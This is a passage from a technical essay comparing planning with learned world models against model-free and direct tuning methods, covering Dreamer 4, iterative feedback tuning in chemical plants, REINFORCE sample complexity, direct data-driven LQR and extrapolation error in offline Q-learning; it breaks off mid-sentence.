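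A weak correlation between prediction accuracy and reward can be harmless, because once a model is good enough for the task, further accuracy doesn't increase the reward. In one experiment with the cart and pole, the reward reached its maximum of about 180 well before the predictions stopped improving.

In their next experiment, Lambert and colleagues took a model with which the agent earned a reward of 176 and altered only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters. They searched for changes that lowered the reward, with a large penalty for any loss of likelihood. The reward fell to 98, while the likelihood rose slightly. This shows that a model can predict its validation data as well as a good one and still be much worse for planning. But because they deliberately searched for such a model, we can't infer from the experiment how often ordinary training produces one. The later results on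 Cube and Reacher are more informative about that, since nobody had altered those models.

Lambert and colleagues also tried weighting data near the best route more heavily in training. This helped when data were scarce, but it requires knowing the best route in advance. *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Wei, Lambert and colleagues, 2023) sorts the proposed remedies into a taxonomy.

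*Efficient Adaptation of Reinforcement Learning Agents to Sudden Environmental Change* (2025) argues that the mismatch is often acceptable while an agent has a single task, because the model only needs to be accurate where the policy takes the agent. It argues that the mismatch becomes critical when the environment changes. Lambert and colleagues found a similar problem when the goal changed. Models from agents that had learned to balance the pole at the centre of the track also worked for nearby positions, but did worse further out, where they had little data.

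### Which prediction errors matter

In *Not All Errors Matter*, Wang, Fan and Huang (2026) built models in which they could choose where errors occurred, to find out which errors harm planning. Their agent moves on an 8×8 grid, where it must pick up a key, open a door and reach a goal within 60 steps. Twelve numbers describe the state, and six of them matter for the task: the coordinates of the agent and the key, whether the agent is carrying the key, and whether the door is open. The other six describe colours and moving distractors, which never affect the reward.

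Wang and colleagues made 48 models by taking the true rules and adding different amounts of noise to the relevant numbers, the irrelevant numbers, or both. They also trained seven neural networks. Across all 55 models, success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with error on the relevant numbers alone. In one pair of models with almost the same total error, the model whose errors were all on irrelevant numbers led to the goal in 97% of runs, while the one with most of its noise on relevant numbers did so in 37%.

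For the 48 artificial models, part of this result follows from the design, because the planner uses only the six relevant numbers, so errors in the others cannot affect it. Errors in the relevant numbers did no harm until they were large enough to put the predicted agent or key in the wrong cell. They did more harm when the planner planned more steps ahead, because each predicted step added to the error.

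What counts as relevant also depends on the task. Wang and colleagues changed the rules so that one colour determined which of two goals was safe and which was a trap. Noise on that colour had been harmless before, but now the success rate of the model with that noise fell from 97% to 82%. A model with similar noise on another colour stayed at 97%, although its total error was slightly larger.

Neither error measure correctly predicted which of the seven trained networks would do better. Both had a correlation of +0.43 with success, so if anything the networks with larger errors did better, though seven networks are too few to establish that. The network with the smallest error on the relevant numbers reached the goal in only 4% of runs. Its training had left out the irrelevant numbers, and the sequences it predicted drifted into states unlike any in its training data.

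Another network learned from 12,000 random moves, which rarely included picking up the key. When the agent did pick up the key, the network predicted a value of 0.19 for carrying it, but the door opens only above 0.5. The model therefore predicted that every plan through the door would fail, and the agent never reached the goal. The planner failed because the model underrated good plans, not because it overrated bad ones. The network's total error was no larger than that of artificial models that succeeded 97% of the time.

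Control engineers often know roughly where a model has to be accurate, but Wang and colleagues tried and failed to estimate from data which numbers were relevant. Their grid is also far simpler than a world model that predicts camera images.

### Agents trained inside a learned model

The Dreamer agents train a policy on experience generated by a world model, so they do not have to search for a plan at every step. *A Tutorial on World Models and Physical AI* (2026) describes how the world model learns together with two other networks, an "actor" that chooses actions and a "critic" that estimates the value of each state. The tutorial also lists model exploitation as a limitation.

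The third version of Dreamer, which Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues (2025) described in *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models*, obtained diamonds in the video game Minecraft. It learned by playing the game, so it could collect new data in the situations its policy reached.

Its successor, Dreamer 4, never played the real game during training. In *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models*, Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap (2025) trained it on 2,541 hours of recorded human play. It first learned to imitate the recorded players and then improved its policy by trial and error inside the world model. An experienced human needs about 20 minutes, or 24,000 mouse and keyboard actions, to get a diamond.

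Hafner and colleagues tested their agent, Dreamer 4, in 1,000 hour-long games of Minecraft. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90% of them and an iron pickaxe in 29%, compared with 11% for an agent that imitated the same recordings with the help of a large vision-language model. It obtained a diamond in about seven games (0.7%). Practising inside the learned world model made the policy faster and more successful than imitation alone, and the improvement was largest for the hardest items. The model's errors evidently did not cancel out the benefit of this practice.

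But Dreamer 4 does not treat its model as true everywhere. Its imagined games start from recorded situations, and a penalty keeps the policy close to the one it learned by imitation. This discourages the policy from entering situations where the model has had little data. Hafner and colleagues gave extra weight to recordings in which players succeeded when training the policy, but not when training the predictor, so that its predictions would not become too optimistic.

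The model was also unusually good. Human players acting inside it could complete 14 of 16 tasks, such as building a wall, compared with 5 for the best earlier Minecraft model tested. But it could take into account only the last 9.6 seconds, and items in the player's inventory sometimes changed for no reason. The other agents in the comparison all learned by imitation, so the experiment does not show how Dreamer 4 would compare with a model-free agent that could practise in the real game.

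Even a successful world model may learn the wrong details. Zenke Lab's *New paper* (2026) points out that training a model to reproduce images can make it focus on details that are visually rich but irrelevant to the task. It announces a variant called Dreamer-CDP, which does not reconstruct images. According to the announcement, earlier models that did not reconstruct images had consistently done worse on difficult benchmarks.

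### Planning and model-free learning from the same data

A fair comparison between planning and model-free learning has to give both the same data. Sobal, Zhang and colleagues (2025) did this in *Learning from Reward-Free Offline Data*, using a fixed set of reward-free recordings of an agent moving around. They trained a latent world model and used it to plan and regularly replan. They compared this approach with five model-free methods, and none of the six could practise on the real system.

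The main task was to go through a door to a given point in another room. Each method learned from 3 million recorded steps. In one dataset, about 35% of the runs went through the door, and in the other none did.

| Method | Success with good data | Success with no runs through the door |
|---|---|---|
| Planning with a learned model | 79.6% | 34.4% |
| HILP | 100.0% | 100.0% |
| HIQL | 96.4% | 26.3% |
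| GCIQL | 93.6% | 22.0% |
| CRL | 89.3% | 14.7% |
| GCBC (imitation) | 86.0% | 8.4% |

With good data, the planner came last. Sobal and colleagues suggest that it gained less from recordings of good routes because its model learned only how the agent moves. When no recorded run went through the door, the planner did better than four of the model-free methods but still failed about two thirds of the time. HILP succeeded every time. It learns a representation in which the distance between two states matches the number of steps between them, and a policy for moving in any direction in that representation.

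However, HILP needed more data than the other methods. The planner did best when data were scarce, with a success rate of almost 50% after only a few thousand recorded steps. It also did better than HILP when Sobal and colleagues tested both, without further training, on the new task of escaping from a pursuer. For this task, they only had to change the sign of the planner's objective, so that it moved away from the given point rather than towards it.

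The planner's clearest advantage was in mazes it had never seen. Every method solved at least 97% of problems in a single familiar maze. But when Sobal and colleagues trained the methods on several mazes and tested them on new layouts, only the planner succeeded reliably, and it did so even after training on just five mazes. This is probably because walls block movement the same way in every maze, while the best route differs.

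Planning took 13.4 seconds per run, about 100 times as long as GCIQL's 0.12 seconds. Sobal and colleagues tested only simple navigation, and they caution that the results may not carry over to physical robots.

### Where the premises hold

The transfer argument depends on agents acting on their model as if it were true. The planners that Tian and colleagues and Sobal and colleagues tested do this, except that they replan. Dreamer 4 does it only partly, because its penalty keeps it close to human play. Its success is therefore evidence for using a learned model with restraint, not for certainty equivalence.

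Whether a plan leads to states where the model is wrong depends on the task. With DINO-WM, the cross-entropy planner still solved every problem it had solved before on PushT and on PointMaze, another navigation task. The errors that did matter had different causes, such as bad labels and a rare event that barely appeared in the training data, so no single property of world models explains them.

The experiments most strongly support the premise that average prediction error is a poor guide to how much performance is lost by acting on a model. This held for the cart and pole, the grid and the Wall task. But two of the most striking cases are artificial, because Lambert and colleagues deliberately altered a model and Wang and colleagues chose where to put the noise.

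The evidence that more search does harm is mixed. Doubling the number of iterations made the planner much worse on Wall but left its success rate on Cube at 0.64. Tripling the number of candidates in each iteration did not significantly improve success on any of the three main tasks, though on Wall the rate was, if anything, slightly higher, at 0.45. With a sound model, a longer search may only waste time. All these experiments took place in simulators or games, where an agent can carry out hundreds of bad plans without causing damage.

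## Tuning the policy on the real system

The planners in these experiments chose by predicted cost, and on the Wall task the predictions kept improving while the real results got worse. An engineer can avoid relying on predictions by trying policies on the real system, measuring their costs, and keeping the changes that help. A trial measures the achieved cost even if the engineer is wrong about the system. But the engineer must be able to run enough trials, the system must survive them, conditions must stay as they were during the trials, and the policies under consideration must include a good one.

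### What a trial measures

In the doubling system with b = 0.55, an engineer whose model has b = 1 chooses a gain of 2 and predicts a cost of 1. A long trial on the real system gives a cost of about 5.26, and trials at higher gains give lower costs.

| Gain | Closed-loop factor p | Achieved cost |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.9 | 5.26 |
| 2.5 | 0.625 | 1.64 |
| 3 | 0.35 | 1.14 |
| 3.64 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 4.5 | −0.475 | 1.29 |

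The trials move the gain towards 3.64, where the cost is the lowest possible, without the engineer having to find out what b is. The agent with three actions could escape its trap similarly. If it tried each action and kept a separate average payoff for each, it would soon settle on action 2, because the losses from action 1 would no longer affect its estimate for action 2.

A trial of limited length gives only a rough estimate of the cost. Over 1,000 steps at a gain of 2, the estimate has a standard error of about 14%, which is accurate enough to show that a gain of 2.5 is better. The standard error is about 4.5% near the best gain, but 1,000 steps still cannot distinguish a gain of 3.4 from one of 3.64, because their costs differ by less than 2%.

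The optimizer's curse also applies to noisy trials, so the gain with the best result tends to be overrated. If 20 gains are equally good and each measurement has a standard error of 5%, the lowest measured cost will be about 9% below the true cost. A new trial of that gain removes this bias, because its error did not affect the choice. Rerunning a wrong model repeats the same error. For example, the model of the doubling system predicts a cost of 1 every time.

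### Iterative feedback tuning

An engineer with one gain to set can try several values. With four or five settings there are too many combinations to try, so the engineer needs to know which way to move each one. This requires the slope of the cost function with respect to each setting, which depends on the unknown system. Hjalmarsson and colleagues stopped fitting models and developed iterative feedback tuning, which obtains the slope from experiments.

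Let the policy be u = Cᵣr − C_y y, where r is the target signal, y the measured output, and Cᵣ and C_y two linear rules that depend on a list of settings ρ. The engineer specifies a desired output yᵈ and wants to minimise

J(ρ) = (1/2N) E[Σ (yₜ − yₜᵈ)² + λ Σ uₜ²]

where N is the number of readings in a run and λ is the weight on control effort. If λ is zero, the slope of J is the average product of two quantities: the output's present error, and the amount by which the output would change if ρ changed slightly. The engineer can measure the error directly. The sensitivity is harder to find, because a small change in the settings acts like an extra signal injected into the loop, and calculating the loop's response to that signal would take a model. The engineer can instead send a suitable signal around the real loop and record what comes out.

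Each iteration consists of three runs with the current controller:

1. Run the system normally with target r and record the output y¹.
2. Run it with r − y¹ as the target, which feeds the recorded output back into the loop, and record y².
3. Run it normally again and record y³.

The estimated sensitivity of the output is then

∂y/∂ρ ≈ (1/Cᵣ) [(∂Cᵣ/∂ρ − ∂C_y/∂ρ) y³ + (∂C_y/∂ρ) y²]

Everything on the right is either part of the engineer's own controller or a recorded signal. The inputs recorded in the same three runs give the corresponding estimate for the effort term.

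The doubling system shows why this works. The policy is u = k(r − x) and the target is zero, so the third run is unnecessary. The first run records the states x¹. If the gain were higher by a tiny amount δ, each state would differ by δz, where

zₜ₊₁ = p zₜ − b x¹ₜ

The engineer cannot calculate z without knowing p and b. But with −x¹ as the target in the second run, the input is −k(x¹ + x²) and the states follow

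x²ₜ₊₁ = p x²ₜ − b k x¹ₜ + wₜ

Dividing this by k gives the equation for z again, plus noise, so the recorded x²/k is a noisy version of the sensitivity the engineer wanted.

To estimate the slope, the engineer multiplies x¹ by x²/k at each step and averages the products. The noise in the second run is independent of the first run, so it contributes nothing on average and the estimate is unbiased. The noise in the first run does no harm, because it is part of the behaviour whose sensitivity the engineer wants to know. In the general method, using y¹ in place of y³ would save a run, but the same noise would then appear in both factors of the product and bias the estimate.

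The engineer then updates the settings:

new ρ = ρ − γ R⁻¹ × (estimated slope)

Here γ is the step size and R adjusts for how strongly the output responds to each setting. R is often the average square of the estimated sensitivities. In the doubling system with γ = 1, and with runs long enough for the noise to average out, five updates raise the gain from 2 to 2.17, 2.46, 2.89, 3.32 and 3.55. The cost falls from 5.26 to 2.87, 1.71, 1.20, 1.03 and 1.00.

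Hjalmarsson and colleagues prove that for a linear system the controller's settings converge to a stationary point, where the slope of the achieved cost is zero. The proof requires that every controller along the way stabilises the system and that the step sizes shrink at a suitable rate. The result holds however complex the system is, so a very simple controller can be tuned on a very complicated system.

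Tuning may reach a stationary point where the controller still performs poorly. Gevers describes tuning a very sluggish controller so that a simulated system would settle at a new level within 20 seconds. When the objective penalised every departure from a prescribed path to the new level, tuning gave an unsatisfactory response. The engineers started again from the same initial settings, but ignored errors during the first 80 seconds and shortened that period by 20 seconds at each iteration, which gave a far better response.

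### Results in chemical plants

The chemical company Solvay used the method on PID controllers, which react to the present error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. The controllers were already in operation, and on some critical loops the company did not let engineers switch off the feedback or provoke oscillations. According to Hjalmarsson and colleagues, the reductions in variance ranged from 25% for the flow in an evaporator to 87% for the temperature in a distillation column, and took two to six iterations.

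For one distillation column, they report the value of the cost function at every iteration. They also predicted this value for each new controller by extrapolating from the slope estimated with the previous controller.

| Controller | Predicted cost | Measured cost |
|---|---|---|
| First | none | 0.80 |
| Second | 0.36 | 1.00 |
| Third | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Fourth | 0.35 | 0.37 |
| Fifth | 0.18 | 0.22 |
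| Sixth | 0.15 | 0.14 |

The second controller had a predicted cost of 0.36 but a measured cost of 1.00, which Gevers attributes to an abnormal disturbance during that run. A trial measures the cost under the disturbances that happen to occur, and an engineer who kept only changes that lowered the measured cost would have rejected this one. The later predictions were close. The improvement also continued outside the tuning runs, with a comparison of two-week periods before and after showing a 70% reduction in the control error.

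These results are good evidence that the method works in a real plant, but weaker evidence that it is better than using a model. Hjalmarsson and colleagues note that such basic loops are often very badly tuned, and in this column the original gain was too low. They do not report how well a controller computed from a newly identified model would have performed on the same column.

Their laboratory test on a motor is closer to the case of a wrong model. The motor's drive had backlash, a small amount of play that makes its response nonlinear. The initial controller worked well on the system without backlash but caused a sustained oscillation on the real one. After six iterations with 30-second runs, the tuned controller rejected the test disturbance far better, although the theory behind the method assumes a linear system.

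### Tuning from a single recording

Iterative feedback tuning needs new runs after every change. *Virtual Reference Feedback Tuning* describes an alternative that computes the settings from one set of recorded inputs and outputs. The engineer specifies how the closed loop should respond to its target, then works out which target would have produced the recorded output if the loop had already behaved that way.

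Suppose an engineer wants the level in a tank to reach its target in one step. The level rises at each step by half the input, but the engineer does not know this. In the recording, an input of 2 raised the level from 10 to 11. If the desired loop had produced this change, the target would have been 11 and the error 1, so the controller needs a gain of 2 to produce the recorded input. With many readings, the engineer fits the controller that best reproduces the recorded inputs from the reconstructed errors.

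This is an ordinary fitting problem and needs no further experiments. But noise in the measured level enters the reconstructed errors and can distort the gain. The method also loses the main advantage of direct tuning, because the engineer does not measure the new policy's performance until it is running.

### Policy gradients

AI researchers use the same idea of following the slope of the achieved cost when they train agents with policy-gradient methods. Tu and Recht (2018), in *The Gap Between Model-Based and Model-Free Methods on the Linear Quadratic Regulator*, analyse a classic one, REINFORCE. The agent adds a small random disturbance η to each action, so that uₜ = K xₜ + ηₜ, and after a run it computes

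g = (1/σ²) Σ ηₜ xₜᵀ Ψₜ

where σ² is the variance of η and Ψₜ is the cost that followed step t. It then changes K by a small multiple of −g. If pushing the action in some direction tends to precede higher costs, the update moves the policy the other way.

Unlike the second run in iterative feedback tuning, the method does not require a linear system, but its estimates can be very noisy. Suppose the doubling system is in state 1 with a gain of 2 and b = 0.55. An extra push of −0.5 lowers the expected square of the next state from 1.81 to 1.39. The system's own noise gives that square a standard deviation of about 2 across attempts, so the agent needs many attempts to detect the benefit. Costs from many steps later add more noise.

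Researchers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, such as the policy's usual cost from the current state. The update then depends on whether the result was better or worse than usual. Calculating a good baseline exactly would require a model the agent does not have, so the agent must estimate the baseline from data too.

### How many more trials

Tu and Recht calculated how much data REINFORCE needs compared with fitting a model by least squares and treating it as true. They studied linear systems with n state variables and d inputs, where the cost depends only on the state and the best policy cancels the state's predictable part at every step. After N runs of T steps each, the amount by which the expected cost exceeds the minimum scales as follows:

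| Method | Excess cost, apart from constants | With n = 10, d = 5, T = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Certainty equivalence | nd / N | 50 / N |
| REINFORCE, advantage baseline | nd² / N | 250 / N |
| REINFORCE, value baseline | T n²d / N | 50,000 / N |
| REINFORCE, simple baseline | T² n³d / N | 50,000,000 / N |

The value baseline is the expected cost from the present state. The advantage baseline also replaces the observed later costs with the expected extra cost of the action taken. The simple baseline is effectively no baseline. In this example, REINFORCE needs roughly 5, 1,000 or 1,000,000 times as many runs as certainty equivalence to reach the same excess cost, depending on the baseline, although the unknown constants could change those figures considerably. The comparison favors REINFORCE because Tu and Recht give it exact baselines. They also prove that no method of this kind can improve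 on nd/N by more than a constant factor over the whole family.

Fitting a model uses the data more efficiently than REINFORCE, because every step provides information about the system, while REINFORCE relies on noisy total costs. In the doubling system, 1,000 steps at a gain of 2 are enough to measure the cost to within about 14%. If the engineer knows that the state doubles, the same steps are enough to estimate b to within about 0.007. The cost of the resulting policy is typically less than 0.1% above that of the best policy.

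But this comparison assumes that the model class contains the real system. Tu and Recht cite a common rule of thumb that model-free methods need more data but end up better because they have no model bias. Their linear systems cannot test whether model-free methods end up better, because the fitted model has no lasting bias. They also chose a family of systems in which REINFORCE is guaranteed to converge to the best policy, which is not true in general. Their results describe the limit of many runs.

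### When more data favours the direct method

Krishnan and Pasqualetti studied the case where the fitted model has a lasting bias. They chose inputs over T steps for a noisy linear system, using records of N earlier experiments. The indirect method fitted a model that predicts each output from only the L most recent inputs and outputs. The direct method minimized the cost over weighted combinations of the recorded experiments.

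Because the system is linear, a weighted sum of past inputs should produce the same weighted sum of past outputs. However, many noisy experiments allow some weighted sums in which the inputs cancel to zero while the noise adds up to an excellent output. These sums appear to show that the system will reach its target without any control, so Krishnan and Pasqualetti excluded them from the search. The direct method did not try its plans on the real system, so noise could mislead it much as a wrong model misleads a planner.

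They found that the indirect method does better with small datasets and the direct method with large ones. The indirect method estimates only about L numbers, while the direct one in effect relies on about T² (it uses an implicit model). The indirect method's variance error therefore shrinks much faster. Apart from constants, the bounds on the squared error are

direct: T² / N  indirect: L² / (N(T − L + 1))

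With T = 5 and L = 2, the direct bound is 25 times as large as the indirect bound. But the direct method's error approaches zero as N grows, while the indirect method approaches a model that is still wrong. Part of this bias comes from noise in the outputs that least squares uses as predictors, and part from choosing L too small.

In their simulations of a system with three state variables, more noise increased the indirect method's bias, so the direct method overtook it with a smaller dataset. A longer horizon made the direct method worse but did not affect the indirect one. Raising L to 4 removed the error caused by using too small a model, but the model then overfit the noise so much that the direct method did better.

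A better method of fitting the model could reduce the bias due to noise, but not the bias from choosing too small a model. Krishnan and Pasqualetti believe that the pattern would hold for other methods, but they tested only these two. The pattern agrees with Tu and Recht's result, in which the model class was correct and certainty equivalence kept its advantage however large the dataset became.

### Trials the system has to survive

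When b = 0.55, only gains between 1.82 and 5.45 stabilise the doubling system. The engineer who starts at 2 is close to the lower limit without knowing it. A trial at 1.5 would multiply the state by 1.175 at every step, which is a factor of about ten million over 100 steps. Iterative feedback tuning lowers this risk by starting from a controller that works and changing it gradually. Engineers can also compare each new controller with the previous one before they run it, and take a smaller step if the change looks too large.

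Even so, Hjalmarsson and colleagues report that the second run, which feeds recorded noise back into the loop, caused excessive vibration in some flexible machines. Engineers can make that signal smaller, but this makes the slope estimate noisier. They can also calculate the slope from an identified model during the first few iterations and switch to experiments once the controller has improved. Separately, if the signals in a run don't vary enough, a controller that destabilises the system may have almost the lowest cost.

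An agent that learns from scratch can fail even when its trials do no damage, because they contain too little information. Suppose an agent earns a reward only after choosing correctly between two actions ten times in a row. A policy that chooses at random succeeds about once in 1,024 attempts. The other attempts all earn zero, so the agent cannot learn from them which choices were right.

Li (2025), in *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning*, proves that because of this kind of problem, any algorithm that knows only which policies it may choose from will, in some systems, need a number of samples that grows exponentially with the number of steps. This is true even if the algorithm can return to earlier states and try again. Those systems are not especially complicated, and methods that learn the values of states can exploit their structure. Li describes the result as a formal version of researchers'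 common belief that "policy learning methods cannot explore".

Solvay's engineers faced a much easier problem. They already had working controllers with only a few settings, and every run showed how far the output was from its target.

### What the policy class leaves out

Trials can only find the best policy among those the engineer is willing to try. When the earlier heater had to serve two targets, carefully refitting a proportional model left a total squared error of 9.27. The engineer can reduce this to 8.96 by measuring the error on the real heater and tuning the ratio of voltage to target directly.

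Direct tuning removes the small part of the loss that came from fitting the model to its own data. The rest remains because the policy still makes the voltage proportional to the target. Warming grows with the square of the voltage, so setting the voltage to the square root of the target would reduce the error to zero, but no proportional rule can do this. A policy class can therefore be misspecified in much the same way as a model class, and more trials do not correct the problem.

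Li's theory therefore requires only that the agent do nearly as well as the best policy in its class, which may be far from the best policy possible. If even the best settings are inadequate, Hjalmarsson and colleagues suggest adding settings to the controller and continuing to tune from the current ones. That could help with the heater if the engineer thought to add a square-root term, but the trials alone would not lead the engineer to that idea.

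The trials must also represent the conditions in which the policy will run. The convergence theorem for iterative feedback tuning assumes that disturbances have the same average size and pattern in every run. Similarly, a gain of 3.64 is best only while b stays at 0.55.

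## The models implicit in model-free methods

An engineer can measure a policy's achieved cost without any model by trying the policy. But many methods that engineers call "direct" or "model-free" estimate the costs of the policies being compared from recorded data, without trying them. This calculation can amount to fitting a model and assuming it is correct.

### Avoiding an error and hiding it

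A method avoids model error if it estimates the achieved cost without relying on a model of the system. If the estimate relies on a model that nobody inspects, any error in that model stays hidden.

A policy can contain information about the system even if the method that produced it used no model. In the doubling system with b = 0.55 and free inputs, trials lead the engineer to a gain of 3.64. An observer who knows that the state doubles and that this gain is the best one can recover b by dividing 2 by 3.64. If the engineer had stopped at a gain of 3, the same division would give the wrong value, 0.67, but that value would have played no part in the engineer's choice, because the engineer compared gains by their measured performance. An observer may therefore be able to infer a model from a policy, but errors in that model affect the method only if the method relied on it.

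The label "model-free" does not guarantee that a method avoids model error. REINFORCE avoids it when run on the real system, but not when run in a simulator, which is itself a model. Many agents also replace some of the observed costs with a learned prediction of future cost, so their estimates depend partly on how they learned that prediction.

### Plans assembled from recordings

The direct method that Krishnan and Pasqualetti studied plans a sequence of inputs by combining recorded experiments. Put the inputs of each experiment in one column of a matrix U, and its outputs in the matching column of Y. If G describes the system and V contains the noise, then

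Y = GU + V

A plan is a list of weights z, one for each experiment. Its inputs are u = Uz, and the predicted outputs are

Yz = Gu + Vz

Krishnan and Pasqualetti restrict the search to the smallest weights that produce the inputs, z = U†u, where U† is the pseudo-inverse of U. The prediction then becomes

Yz = (G + VU†)u

The method therefore plans as if the system were G + VU†. This implicit model equals YU†, the least-squares fit of the outputs to the inputs, so the direct method is certainty equivalence with a large model. The model's error, VU†, is variance error because it averages zero and shrinks as experiments accumulate.

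Suppose that G = 1, so the output is the input plus noise, and that two experiments with an input of 1 gave outputs of 1.2 and 0.9. The smallest weights are equal, which makes the implicit model 1.05. To get an output of 3, the planner applies an input of 2.86, which produces 2.86 on average. Without the restriction to the smallest weights, the planner could add ten times the first experiment and subtract ten times the second, which predicts an output of 3 from an input of 0. Krishnan and Pasqualetti call such plans "entirely misleading", since the predicted output is only recorded noise. This is model exploitation, even though the method does not explicitly fit a model.

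### A controller that does nothing

De Persis and Tesi devised a direct method for LQR that finds the exact optimal gain when the recorded data contain no noise. It uses weighted sums of recorded transitions, each consisting of a state, an input and the next state. Without noise, these sums also satisfy the system's equation, so the method can treat them as transitions the system could make.

Zeng, Bako and Ozay, in *Noise Sensitivity of Direct Data-Driven Linear Quadratic Regulator by Semidefinite Programming*, applied the unmodified method to noisy data. One of their systems is xₜ₊₁ = 2xₜ + uₜ + wₜ with a cost of x² + u² per step, for which the best gain is 1.618. The method returned this gain from four noise-free moments, but it returned zero with noise of 0.1 or 0.2 at each step. The weights in the last column show how this can happen.

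| Moment | State | Input | Next state | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 2.2 | 20 |
| 2 | 2.2 | 0.1 | 4.7 | −30 |
| 3 | 4.7 | 0.1 | 9.7 | 10 |
| 4 | 9.7 | 0.1 | 19.7 | 0 |
| Weighted sum | 1 | 0 | 0 | |

In the weighted sum, a state of 1 falls to 0 without any input, so a system that behaved this way would need no control. The method therefore predicts a cost of 1 for noise of variance 1. Without control, the real state doubles at every step, and the lowest achievable cost is 4.24.

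Zeng and colleagues prove that, for a system with one state variable and one input, the gain is zero with probability one, however small the noise. The proof requires only that the recording cover at least three moments and that the states and inputs vary enough. A longer recording does not help, because it gives more ways to combine the noise. They have not proved the result for larger systems, but they observed the same behaviour in them. In 100 random systems with five state variables, with 20 recordings of each, a noise variance of 0.00001 always led to a gain of zero.

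### Direct methods that amount to identification

The remedy is again to restrict the weights. *On the Certainty-Equivalence Approach to Direct Data-Driven LQR Design* adds a constraint to the same method that excludes any part of the weights for which the weighted sum of the recorded states and inputs is zero. It proves that the method then gives the same policy as fitting A and B by least squares and treating the estimates as true. The result requires the recorded data to vary enough to determine A and B uniquely. A large enough penalty on the unwanted part of the weights has the same effect as the constraint.

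Because of this equivalence, the direct method, like certainty equivalence, stabilises the real system whenever the noise is small enough compared with the signal, whatever the noise's distribution. But it is also affected by the identified model's errors. For the four noisy moments in the table, least squares gives a = 2.01 and b = 2.41, although b is really 1. The resulting gain is about 0.75, so the state still grows by 25% a step. An engineer who fitted the model explicitly would see an estimate of b based on four readings, all taken with the same small input, whereas the direct calculation gives the same gain without showing that estimate.

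A similar equivalence holds in model reference control. If M is the response to the target that the designer prescribes for the closed loop, the ideal controller is

C = M / (G(1 − M)), which rearranges to G = M / (C(1 − M))

Every controller is therefore ideal for exactly one model of the system, and choosing a controller from data also chooses a model.

In the earlier example, a tank's level rises at each step by 0.5 times the input, and the ideal gain is 1/0.5, or 2. Suppose the designer applies an input of 2 twice, and noise makes the level rise by 1.5 and then by 0.5. Virtual reference feedback tuning then gives a gain of 1.6, because the noise distorts its fit. Campestrini, Eckhard and colleagues, in *Model Reference Control Design by Prediction Error Identification*, instead fit the inverse of the controller, which keeps the noise in the output, as the fitting method assumes. That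 gives an inverse of 0.5 and the correct gain of 2. But 0.5 is also the tank's coefficient, so the designer has identified the system.

Campestrini and colleagues conclude that for model reference control the opposition between direct methods and identification is "essentially meaningless". Their argument requires a linear system with one input and one output, and an objective that gives an algebraic relation between the controller and the system. Even then, the two approaches can differ in how many parameters they estimate. In one of their examples, a designer who uses everything known about the prescribed response estimates two parameters. Leaving more of the controller free adds a third, which increases the variance error.

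Campestrini, Eckhard and colleagues later qualified the conclusion in *Data-Driven Model Reference Control Design by Prediction Error Identification* (2015). The model-based route is better if the controller class contains the ideal controller, because it has no bias and less variance. Otherwise, bias usually dominates, and leaving the controller free reduces it. In their simulations of that second case, the freest design tended to perform best on average. That design still fits the controller to recorded data, however, so the result need not be the controller in its class with the lowest achieved cost.

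### Values that match a wrong model

Q-learning is a temporal-difference learning method, which means it learns partly from its own later estimates. When a problem is too large for a table of values, the agent has to share parameters between states, and its values can then contain a model's errors.

Ronald Parr and colleagues proved in 2008 that this correspondence is exact for linear estimates. Suppose one agent describes each state by a list of features, estimates a fixed policy's value as a weighted sum of those features, and learns the weights by temporal differences. A second agent uses least squares to fit two linear models to the same data, one to predict the reward from the features and one to predict the next features. If the second agent then calculates the policy's value as if both models were true, it gets the same values as the first.

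A small example has one feature, which is 1 in state A, 2 in state B and 0 at the end of the run. The agent moves from A to B with no reward, and from B to the end with a reward of 1. At γ = 0.9, the true values of A and B are 0.9 and 1. The agent estimates the value as w times the feature. Temporal-difference learning settles where the errors, weighted by the feature, cancel out:

1 × (0 + 0.9 × 2w − w) + 2 × (1 − 2w) = 0

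This gives w = 0.625, so the agent values A at 0.625 and B at 1.25.

The least-squares models for the same two steps predict a reward of 0.4 times the feature and a next feature of 0.4 times the current one. The value per unit of feature is therefore also 0.4 / (1 − 0.9 × 0.4) = 0.625. An engineer who saw the second model would reject it, since the feature doubles from A to B. The temporal-difference agent makes the same error without representing the model explicitly.

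Fitting w to the returns the agent received, 0.9 from A and 1 from B, gives 0.58. This estimate does not depend on a model of what follows a state. It is still inaccurate, but only because the value class is limited to multiples of the feature, and no multiple fits both values.

### Untried actions in fixed data

A Q-learning agent that learns from a fixed dataset cannot try an action to check whether its value estimate is too high. Yet its update uses the highest estimate for the next state, even if that estimate is for an action that does not appear in the data.

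Suppose that a recording contains a single state and one action, which pays 1 and leaves the agent where it was. At γ = 0.9, repeating this action is worth 10. A second action, absent from the recording, really pays nothing. If the agent's network generalises in such a way that it always rates the second action 5% above the first, the estimate for the recorded action settles where

Q = 1 + 0.9 × 1.05 × Q

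This gives Q = 18.2 for the tried action and 19.1 for the untried one. The agent chooses the untried action every time and earns nothing. If the network overrated that action by 12%, the estimates would grow without limit.

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup called this problem "extrapolation error" in 2019. They found that standard deep Q-learning methods could do much worse than the agent whose experience they learned from. Their remedy kept the learner's choices close to the recorded actions. Conservative Q-learning, from 2020, lowers the estimated values of actions that the data do not support. Implicit Q-learning, from 2021, never evaluates actions outside the data during training. HIQL and GCIQL, two of the methods that outperformed the planner with good data in Sobal and colleagues' comparison, build on implicit Q-learning. Researchers have thus had to add constraints to model-free learning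 from recorded data, as they have to planning with world models.

### Agents that can pursue many goals

The value estimates above concern one task. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) proves that the policy of an agent competent at many tasks determines the probabilities with which the system moves from state to state, and gives a procedure for extracting them from the policy.

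Suppose a robot's push opens a sticky door with some probability P. An observer offers the robot a choice between two goals. One is to press a red button and then have the door open at most k times in 50 pushes. The other is to press a blue button and then have it open more than k times in 50 pushes. A competent robot presses the button for the more likely outcome. The observer repeats the offer for each k and notes where the robot switches from blue to red. If it switches at about k = 25, P is about a half. An imperfect robot may choose wrongly when the two outcomes are almost equally likely, which makes the switching point less precise.

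The theorem measures competence by the depth n, the largest number of sub-goals the agent can complete in order, and the failure rate δ. On every goal up to that depth, the agent's chance of success must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. The error in the extracted probability P̂ then satisfies

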